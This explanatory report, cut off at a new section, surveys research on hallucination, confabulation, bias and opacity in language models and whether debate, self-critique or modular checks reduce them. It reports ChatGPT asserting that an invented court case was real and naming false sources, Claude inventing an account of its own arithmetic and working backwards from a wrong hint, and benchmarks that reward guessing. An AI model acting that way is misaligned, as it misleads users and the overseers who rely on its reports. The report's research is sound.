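# Can dialectical or modular architectures reduce hallucination, confabulation, bias and opacity in large generative models?

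## What are the four faults, and what is a dialectical or modular architecture?

Large generative models are neural networks that produce new text, images or sound after training on large collections of existing material. The language models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are the most familiar kind. These models present falsehoods as fact (hallucination) and invent accounts of their own reasons and sources (confabulation). Their output is systematically skewed (bias), and even their makers struggle to find out what inside a model produced a given sentence (opacity).

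Better training reduces some of these faults. Another approach is to change the architecture, meaning the way engineers put a system together. In a dialectical architecture, the same model or another one generates objections to an answer before the system accepts it. A modular architecture has parts with separate jobs, which people can examine, test or replace one at a time.

### How a language model produces text

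A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model outputs a special token that marks the end or the text reaches a maximum length (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026).

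There are so many unlikely tokens that sampling directly from the model's probabilities picks one often enough to make the text incoherent. Most systems therefore adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a sentence begins "The court held that the claim was", and the only candidates for the next word are "barred" at 0.6, "timely" at 0.3 and "moot" at 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares these numbers and rescales them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. "Barred" becomes more likely, but the program still picks "timely" about one time in five, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

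In this loop, the model computes from its weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and its context window, which is the text available to it. It does not look anything up. The window holds the instructions, any supplied documents, and the conversation so far, including the model's own output. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes how earlier text loses its influence when it no longer fits in the window. An agent is one instance of a model with its own instructions and its own view of the conversation, and a single model can run as many agents at once.

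### A court case that never happened

In early 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to look for case law. His client had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca argued that the suit came too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Schwartz took ChatGPT for a sort of super search engine and wanted decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. The judge later reviewed his prompts, which included "show me more cases", in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023). One of the cases ChatGPT supplied, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, did not exist, though it came with a court, a year and a page reference in the Federal Reporter, a standard series of American court decisions. Its page reference and docket number belonged to other decisions.

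Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. When he asked for the source, ChatGPT apologised for the earlier confusion and named Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases, according to CBS News' *A lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a court filing*.

The lawyers and their firm paid a $5,000 penalty, and many others have since made the same mistake. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* collects court decisions from around the world that deal with AI-invented material. It held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to the legal-data company Vaquill. These numbers do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. Some of the rise may also come from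 courts looking harder.

### Hallucination

*Varghese* is a false claim about the world. A model can also depart from a document it was given. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary might contradict the article by saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine, or it might add that China had begun testing a COVID-19 vaccine, which isn't in the article. Researchers call the contradiction intrinsic and the addition extrinsic.

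In language research, the older meaning of "hallucination" is output that departs from its source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the term to work on machine translation, where it referred to translations unrelated to the original sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the document did not support, even if the passage was true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 1998 when the supplied text gives 2001 as Google's founding year. The answer is correct but contradicts the text. Agreement with the world is usually called factuality, and agreement with the source is called faithfulness.

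The difference determines what a checker has to look at. Several decisions cited in *Varghese* exist but don't contain the words it quotes from them. If Schwartz had pasted one of those decisions into the chat and got the same false quotation back, comparing the two texts would have exposed the error. But someone had to consult a trusted record of court decisions to expose *Varghese* itself.

Some researchers define hallucination more narrowly. *HalluLens* (2025) limits the term to output that conflicts with the training data or the input, which excludes answers that were correct during training but are now out of date. This distinction is sensible for someone who wants to repair a model, but it matters less to readers, because an outdated answer still misleads them. The broader definition is more useful here: output that the model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the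 material it was given.

The last condition excludes "I don't know". Declining to answer when the answer is not known is called abstention, and it avoids the fault. Many studies blur this distinction. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own work. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore include answers in which the model expressed uncertainty.

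### Confabulation

"Confabulation" is used even less consistently than "hallucination". Many writers treat the two as synonyms, and some prefer "confabulation" because, as *Confabulation* (2024) notes, it does not imply that a model has sensory experiences. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) gave it a technical meaning, an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, in that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions.

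Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean nearly the opposite. They put each question to a model in up to 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and sampling settings. If the model never answers correctly and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". Under this scheme, a wrong answer about Sotorasib is an illusion. Yarin Gal of Oxford co-wrote both papers.

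Psychologists use the word in a fourth way, which *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) reviews. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that healthy people, when asked why they preferred one item to another, gave plausible reasons that did not match how they had chosen. This report follows that use, and from here on confabulation means a model's invented account of its own reasons or sources. The reply about Westlaw and LexisNexis is an example.

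The fault needs its own name because it can accompany a correct answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside the company's model Claude as it added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. Asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains how such a gap can arise. The model produces its explanation through a further computation that starts from the answer already written, and this computation need not involve whatever produced the answer. An explanation that does name the real cause is called faithful, which is a different use of the word from the one for documents.

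### Bias and opacity

Bias here means a systematic tilt in output, and three kinds need separate treatment. The most familiar is stereotype. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how six models judge an author's age from a text. When one of them, DeepSeek V4, explained its mistakes, 68 of its 114 explanations used some form of the word "stereotype". It acknowledged, for instance, that it had taken enthusiasm for sport as a sign of adolescence. DeepSeek V4 named the bias more fluently than the other models did, but stereotypes also influenced its judgments the most.

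Political slant is a lean towards one side of a public dispute, as when a model asked to argue for and against a tax regularly makes the stronger case for the same side. Deference is a tilt towards a majority, an authority or a confident speaker. Anthropic's researchers saw a form of it when they gave Claude a hard mathematics problem with a wrong hint, and Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint to write out steps that led to it. In a group of models, a second opinion might correct a stereotype, but the pressure to agree increases deference.

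Opacity is the difficulty of finding out what in a system produced a given output. A language model develops its strategies in training rather than getting them from engineers, and Anthropic states that its developers do not understand how models do most of what they do. Its tracing method took a few hours of human effort on prompts of a few dozen words and captured only a fraction of the computation. El Ganadi (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Knowledge* that opacity makes the other faults harder to catch, since users cannot audit where a claim came from. For example, nothing in ChatGPT's output showed the origin of *Varghese*, and the clerk of a federal appeals court had to confirm that no such ruling existed.

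### The two families

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a simple example of each design. In retrieval, a search component fetches passages from an approved set of sources and gives them to the model as it answers. This is modular because a hospital can inspect or replace the sources without changing the model. Chain-of-verification is dialectical even though it uses only one model, which checks the facts in its own draft before giving a final answer.

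Dialectical and modular architectures overlap, since a debate among agents has parts, each with its own transcript, and a modular pipeline can include a critic. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) makes the usual argument for modularity, which is that a failure in one module need not destabilise the rest and that people can debug each module's output separately. This holds only if each part has a job that a person can name and check. When engineers train all the parts together as one network, the resulting division of labour may make no sense to a human reader.

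Both ideas are older than chatbots. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky proposed that intelligence arises from many small agents, none of them intelligent alone. Robert Jacobs and colleagues introduced mixtures of experts in 1991, with several sub-networks and a gate that learns how much weight to give each one. In 2016, Jacob Andreas and colleagues built neural module networks, which answer a question about an image by assembling small networks to match the structure of the question. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. Two AI systems would argue before a human judge, so that people could supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided. Yilun Du and colleagues adapted the idea to factual accuracy in 2023. In their version, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their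 own, without a human judge. Most later experiments use the term "multi-agent debate" in this sense.

### Three ways an added part can help

An added component can supply information the model lacked, apply a better rule for choosing among answers the model could already produce, or record what caused the output. A component that does none of these has no evident way of reducing any of the four faults.

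A better rule for choosing among a model's answers can improve accuracy without adding new facts. If a model answers a question correctly in 60 of every 100 samples, the most common answer among many independent samples is almost always right. Researchers call this majority vote self-consistency when one model produces all the answers. But if the model gives the same wrong answer in 60 of every 100 samples, the vote makes that error almost certain. Kim and colleagues found a matching pattern when they re-evaluated 14 published methods. The methods meant to correct errors worked far better where some rephrasing could bring out the right answer than where none could. Errors that no rephrasing can fix probably require outside information, and even that did not always correct them.

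A transcript shows which words the agents exchanged, but only a further test can establish whether those words produced the verdict.

Dialectical and modular architectures use extra computation, and a single model might do as well with the same amount. A fair test is therefore an equal-budget comparison, in which every method can use the same amount of computation. Different models also often make the same mistakes on the same questions, and these correlated errors mean that a second model's opinion adds less than it seems to.

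Schwartz's request for a supporting case shows how the designs differ.

| Design | What happens to the request | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Self-criticism | The model rereads its draft and looks for reasons to doubt *Varghese*. | A rule |
| Majority vote | The model answers many times; a program keeps the commonest case, or abstains if the answers scatter. | A rule |
| Multi-agent debate | Several agents each propose a case, read the other proposals and revise. | A rule, and information if the agents differ in training or documents |
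| Reviewer or judge | A reviewer checks or revises the draft; a judge gives a verdict after reading the evidence or arguments. | A rule, and information if it sees something the writer did not |
| Retrieval | A search engine fetches real decisions and places them in the context window. | Information, and a record of the documents in view |
| Citation checker | A program looks up the page reference, finds a different case there and blocks the answer. | Information and a rule |
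| Small steps | One step frames the legal question, the next lists cases, and a later one confirms that each exists. | A record of the step at which the invented case came in |
| Network with readable parts | Engineers trace which internal components favoured the name "Varghese". | A record |

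## Why do language models make things up, and can an added component help?

Whether a checker or a second opinion can help depends on why the model went wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to both stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The paper argues that this produces false statements even if every sentence in the text is true. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, largely by rewarding good answers. According to the paper, this fails to remove the false statements because the usual tests reward guessing.

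In one of its examples, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Why predicting text produces false statements

The argument compares writing true statements with a task that looks easier, which is telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are plausible false ones picked at random. A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement it might produce. Kalai and colleagues treat the model as accepting a statement if that probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. They then prove that:

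rate of false output ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Here, δ is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the training text.

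The proof covers two kinds of mistake on the test. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a fairly high probability, so it will also produce it fairly often. If the model rejects true statements, it gives a low probability to some of what people write. A calibrated model produces low-probability statements as often as they occur in real text, but almost all the possible low-probability statements are false, so most of the ones it produces are false too.

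Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is only 1/364. No pattern connects names to dates, so a model can't distinguish the right date from the wrong ones if the training text never gave it. Its error rate on the test can then approach one half, the rate for random guessing, and the bound on false output approaches 100%.

The paper estimates how many facts are missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With ten thousand examples this term is about 0.9, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative, but with a hundred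 million it is only about 0.015. The bound doesn't apply to facts that appear many times, such as country capitals, which models rarely get wrong.

It probably doesn't explain *Varghese* either. Kalai and Vempala point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that published articles usually appear in many places, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references to them. The same is probably true of reported court decisions. The more likely cause is that a neural network is a poor way to store a catalogue, which a database can fix.

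Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a miscalibrated model could predict the text better by rescaling its probabilities. A model could still avoid all falsehoods if it consisted of a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. That system would predict ordinary text very badly, so pretraining would never produce it. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained.

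### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain. But most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under WildBench's grading instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

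The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, where t is a threshold that the examiner picks. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns it p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) points on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than t.

If a model is 60% sure of its answer, it should abstain at t = 0.75, because a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer loses 1 point, so answering scores +0.2 on average and the model should answer. With no penalty, answering scores +0.6 on average, and the model would still gain by guessing if it were only 1% sure.

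The same incentive can operate during training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, teaches models to stop declining if it rewards only correct outcomes. Learning always to produce something could explain why training on school arithmetic problems made models hallucinate more about software tools. This is an interpretation of other people's experiments, and according to the paper, fixing all the failures it discusses without any form of abstention would refute it.

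In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version of the birthday paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which includes a test of an added component. The test used 4,326 short factual questions and four leading models. The component had each model answer every question twice, then asked the same model whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The wrong-answer figures below are calculated from the published scores.

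| Model | Right answers, alone → with check | Wrong answers, alone → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but a developer who ranks systems by accuracy would reject it. When the researchers subtracted a point for each wrong answer, all four models scored higher with the check.

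Stating the one-point penalty in the question produced some of this gain without any added component. It raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22, about the same as with the check alone (0.21). GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 with the penalty stated, 0.28 with the check alone and 0.30 with both. The check also needs about three model calls per question, so the two methods did not use equal amounts of computation.

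### Do the proofs of inevitability cover a system with added parts?

Several papers prove that hallucination is unavoidable under certain assumptions. If those assumptions held for every possible system, no architecture could eliminate the fault.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of the once-seen-facts bound. They assumed error-free training text, arbitrary facts such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, and a calibrated model that generates text without a prompt. They warned that the result does not make hallucination inevitable, since post-training can reduce it by making the model less calibrated. The 2025 paper added prompts and abstentions, but its bound still applies only to models close to calibrated. Looking facts up in a database also avoids the bound, and Kalai and Vempala recommend it even if the database contains only the training data. They see no statistical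 reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, because a filter could compare the output with the document.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives a more sweeping proof. It uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. We can number all the models in some large class, such as those that run within a given time limit, and all possible questions. We then define the "truth" so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. If the right answer to each question also differs from the answers of all lower-numbered models, every model is wrong infinitely often.

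The proof assumes that a model learns only from example questions and answers, and that the truth could be any function a computer can calculate. Several models working together count as one model, so the theorem covers a majority vote and, by the same reasoning, a debate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a second model that corrects the first. But Xu and colleagues state that their theorem does not apply to a system that gets outside knowledge from a database or search engine. They also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although one that answers any unfamiliar question will be wrong under some possible truth.

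This is a weak basis for pessimism about real systems. The proof constructs a "truth" specifically to contradict the models, and real facts such as birthdays and court decisions aren't chosen that way. A model can also be wrong on infinitely many questions but still be wrong very rarely. For example, if only one in a billion questions people ask is longer than a million characters, a model could fail on every possible question of that length, of which there are infinitely many, and almost nobody would notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucination can be as close to zero as one likes. Their theorem doesn't establish that anyone has such data, so it doesn't show that current models can achieve this.

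If a system can abstain, the question becomes how much it can answer rather than whether it must be wrong. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers programs that always reply "yes", "no" or "abstain". For any formal theory to which Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies, no such program can say yes to every statement that the theory proves and no to every statement that it refutes. A program could search for a proof and a refutation side by side, but it would run forever on statements that have neither.

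This result holds for any computer program, so adding a search tool or a panel of debaters does not avoid it if the whole system is still a program. However, it is a worst-case limit on formal questions. It does not predict how often a system will get everyday questions wrong, and it does not apply to simpler theories such as arithmetic with addition alone. None of these proofs rules out a useful system that looks up facts, abstains when it finds nothing and is almost never wrong.

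### How a model settles between answering and abstaining

Models often contain signs that a question has no answer, but answer it anyway. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts responsible for this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They compared answerable questions with three other kinds: questions with no known answer, questions about passages that don't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed.

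Just before a model produces its first token, it scores every candidate token. The researchers subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know", from the highest score among tokens that begin an answer. The sign of this margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had picked up something relevant to whether a question could be answered, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

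To find the responsible parts, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network. They tuned the gates to make the model answer what it could and decline the rest, then applied pressure to open or close them all. The components whose gates resisted it were the ones that mattered, typically about 5% of the total. Components that promote answering are concentrated in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Multiplying the output of the answering components by ten removed nearly all mistaken abstentions, but multiplying that of the abstaining components by a thousand still left many mistaken answers.

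A small separate network was then trained to read these components and decide whether the model should answer. It was right 81% of the time, against 69% for the model's own margin, and mistaken abstentions fell from 32% to 13%. It was only about two points better than the best existing detector, which also reads internal states. An identical network that read randomly chosen components did no better than the margin. A method that abstained when different models disagreed was right 67% of the time, which suggests that a model's internal state can be a better guide than agreement between models.

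This added component supplies a better rule but no new facts. It needs access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have. Nguyen and colleagues tested only whether a model should answer at all, so their results don't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when Kalai's birthday is.

### Where single models stand

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures both knowledge and abstention. The original set has 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models get no documents or tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers,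 partly correct answers and abstentions.

A model can have a high hallucination rate even when few of its responses are false. If it answers 90 questions in 100 correctly, gets 8 wrong and abstains on 2, its hallucination rate is 80%, although only 8% of its responses are false. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question, and therefore scored zero, would have come fourth out of 36.

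In March 2026, The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported a record low hallucination rate of 22% for Grok 4.20, which xAI also sells in a multi-agent version. By early December, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had reached 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The two records are not strictly comparable because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy.

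Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best net score in December, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. These figures imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong. That is more than half of the 21% that it failed to answer correctly, so it still often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, which suggests that a model can abstain well without broad knowledge.

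These results show that a system can become much better at abstaining without looking anything up. The scores can't prove that training caused the improvement, though that is the obvious explanation, because Artificial Analysis sees only what a company's service returns, and the service could run a hidden check like the one in the *Nature* experiment. Short factual questions also don't show how often a model makes mistakes in a long report or a chain of reasoning. Still, anyone who proposes an added component should now compare it with a single model that already abstains well, because a model that always guesses is much easier to beat.

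### Which causes could an added part reach?

Mohsin and colleagues group the sources of hallucination into theoretical limits, flawed data, misaligned evaluation and a trade-off between creativity and accuracy. Asking what correcting a hallucination would require is more useful for choosing an architecture.

When a model lacks a fact, the system needs a source that has it, such as a search engine, a database or another model whose training text included the fact. More copies of the same model can't supply a birthday that was missing from its training text, but if their answers differ, as DeepSeek-V3's three dates did, the system can treat the disagreement as a sign that the fact is missing and abstain.

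Bad incentives are mainly for the people who train and grade models to fix. An added part can enforce a stricter threshold for answering, as the consistency check did, but only if developers accept lower accuracy. A search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guesses when the search finds nothing.

An added component seems most likely to help with reasoning errors, because the system already has everything it needs to answer correctly. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and found the single D. A one-line program could do the same. A reviewer could also catch such an error if checking the answer is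 easier than producing it. Some problems require more computation than any practical system can perform, and the only remedy for those is to abstain.

Falsehoods in the training text are harder to deal with. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time, and neither a majority vote among its answers nor a second model trained on the same websites is likely to expose it. An added component can correct the error only if it uses better evidence than the training text, and a search engine may find the same misconception.

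## Can a model find its errors by arguing against itself?

In the simplest dialectical architecture, one model writes an answer, argues against it, and then writes a new answer that takes both into account. The model receives no outside information, so any improvement has to come from choosing better among answers it could already produce.

### Thesis, antithesis, synthesis

Abdali, Goksen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflecting Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a loop. The model starts with a thesis, lists its defects and writes an opposing view, the antithesis. It then combines the two in a synthesis, by qualifying the conflicting claims or rejecting some of them, and the synthesis becomes the thesis of the next round.

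One run started from the claim that energy is continuous. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the objection that electrons in atoms have discrete energy levels, then a synthesis in which energy is continuous in classical settings and quantized in quantum ones. Four more rounds mostly added caveats about the scales in between.

The antithesis uses the same temperature in every round, usually 0.5. The synthesis temperature can fall each round according to τ(i) = τ₀ × e^(−θi), where i is the round number, starting from zero, and θ sets how fast the temperature falls. With τ₀ = 0.7 and θ = 0.3, the first five rounds run at about 0.70, 0.52, 0.38, 0.28 and 0.21. The falling temperature is meant to make the model explore at first and refine later. In tests, neither a falling nor a constant temperature was consistently better.

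Abdali and colleagues measured novelty and reasoning, but not how often the model states falsehoods in ordinary use. To test novelty, they had three language models vote on whether each synthesis followed the instructions and added something new, and they stopped the loop when the majority voted no. This test is weak because the models compared each synthesis only with the thesis before it, so textbook physics can pass as a new idea.

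For reasoning tasks, the researchers dropped the vote and ran up to three rounds. They compared this method with Self-Refine, an earlier method in which a model comments on its own answer and revises it. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the two methods scored within one percentage point for all five models. The gains over Self-Refine were larger on some harder variants. On one, GPT-4o-mini scored 77%, compared with 71% using Self-Refine, but on another, GPT-4o scored about a point lower than it did with Self-Refine. On MMLU Pro, an exam that also tests knowledge, the differences ranged from −0.2 to +4.6 points.

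These figures slightly overstate the method's performance because they use whichever temperature setting did better on each test. Three rounds also take about seven model calls, and the comparison did not include a majority vote using the same number of calls.

The scheme only loosely follows Hegel. The summary of his method as thesis, antithesis and synthesis is associated with a later German philosopher, Heinrich Moritz Chalybäus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hegel's Dialectics*, the opposing sides in Hegel's logic are different definitions of a concept. Hegel thought each opposition grows out of the limits of the concept before it, whereas the prompted model can object from any angle, as Abdali and colleagues acknowledge.

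### The same three steps as a test

Abbasloo (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, used thesis, antithesis and synthesis to test 21 models. In this test, called SIEV, one agent answers a question, a second agent running the same model argues for a different answer, and the first agent then updates its own. Every model did worse after the synthesis than with its first answer, both on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. These are some of the GSM8K results:

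| Model | First answer right | Right after synthesis | Antithesis gave a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.1% | 93.6% | 95.5% |
| o3-mini | 96.1% | 91.6% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.9% | 84.2% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5 | 96.8% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5-chat | 96.4% | 56.2% | 85.2% |

Abbasloo takes the losses as a sign of fragile reasoning, but the test mainly measures how easily a model gives in to a confident but wrong objection, a bias called deference. The second agent had to challenge the first answer "no matter what", even if it was right. Since the first answers were right about 96% of the time, nearly every different answer was wrong, and the synthesis could raise accuracy by at most four points. o3 resisted the wrong objections very well. The small loss for o3-mini is weaker evidence of resistance, because its critic seldom disagreed.

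Models can also reject a correct antithesis. GPT-5 got one physics question wrong, produced an antithesis with the right answer, and then kept its original answer.

Both studies tested GPT-4o on GSM8K. It scored 95.5% with Abdali and colleagues' procedure and 84.2% under SIEV. The wording of the instructions probably explains much of the gap. In the first study, the model had to list where the two solutions agreed and what was wrong with each, and then write a third. In SIEV, it received only the objections and an instruction to update its answer.

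### Why self-correction can lower accuracy

Thesis and antithesis are a formal version of asking a model to check its work, which users often try. Early studies reported large gains from this. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that several of those studies had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With the key, GPT-3.5 improved from 76% to 90% on a test of everyday knowledge. Without it, one round of self-correction cut GPT-3.5's score on the same test to 38%, and two rounds cut GPT-4's score on GSM8K from 95.5% to 89.0%.

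Some other gains came from poor first prompts. In one writing task, the request for a revision contained instructions that the original request had left out. When Huang and colleagues added those instructions to the original request, the first attempt scored 82% and self-correction lowered it to 75%.

Simple arithmetic shows why accurate models have the most to lose. Suppose a model is right with probability p, and a review repairs a share r of its wrong answers but spoils a share d of its right ones. The change in accuracy is:

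(1 − p) × r − p × d

When 95% of the first answers are right (p = 0.95), there are 19 right answers for every wrong one. Review then raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it repairs (r) is more than 19 times the share of right answers it spoils (d). A review that repairs half of the errors still lowers accuracy if it spoils more than one in 38 right answers. An imperfect checker can still help, though. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves, for a simplified problem solved in steps, that checking improves accuracy as long as the checker's rates of accepting bad steps and rejecting good ones are low enough.

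The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concluded that self-correction works in tasks where reliable external feedback is available.

### Errors that models miss only in their own text

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by placing the same error in different places. A model corrected the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 when it appeared in a user's message, but ended its turn without comment when the same statement was placed at the start of its own reply.

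Tsui tested 14 open models without special training in reasoning and found an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, meaning they recovered from an error in their own reply only about a third as often as from the same error in a user's message. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41%.

Planted errors make the problem look bigger than it is in practice. When Tsui took errors that models had made unprompted and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. That supports reviewing a draft in a fresh session, as *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes, but the models still missed most of the errors.

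Training seems to cause the blind spot. Developers turn a base model into an assistant using example conversations that are mostly polished answers, and the typical one contains no words such as "wait" or "hmm" that introduce a correction. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89%, and training one small model on about 5,300 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76%.

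### Have reasoning models changed the picture?

Reasoning models learn to write out long working, with many corrections, before they answer. Tsui found that they have little or no blind spot, which looks like a major change since 2023.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *First Try Matters* that most of the reasoning models they tested rarely corrected a wrong answer by checking it. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight models and marked every point at which a model reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the checking that followed confirmed the answer already reached, and for most models less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the output and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

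These findings are compatible. Kang and colleagues counted only corrections made after a complete answer, so an error that the model fixes earlier appears in their results as a better first answer. Their training experiment fits this explanation. They trained two smaller models on solutions that continued to a sixth possible answer, and compared them with models trained on solutions cut off at the first. The longer solutions raised accuracy by about 4 points, nearly all through better first answers, with later corrections contributing 0.3 points.

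Reasoning models also don't check their work most on the problems where they most need to. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that checking often makes up a third or more of their reasoning steps, and that it was most frequent on a set of problems easier than the study's competition problems. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small models, longer reasoning during self-correction is associated with lower accuracy.

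Training has therefore made self-correction more useful, but mostly during the first attempt at an answer. A model still rarely improves its own finished answer by reviewing it. The eight models that Kang and colleagues studied date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Chain-of-verification: checking without sight of the draft

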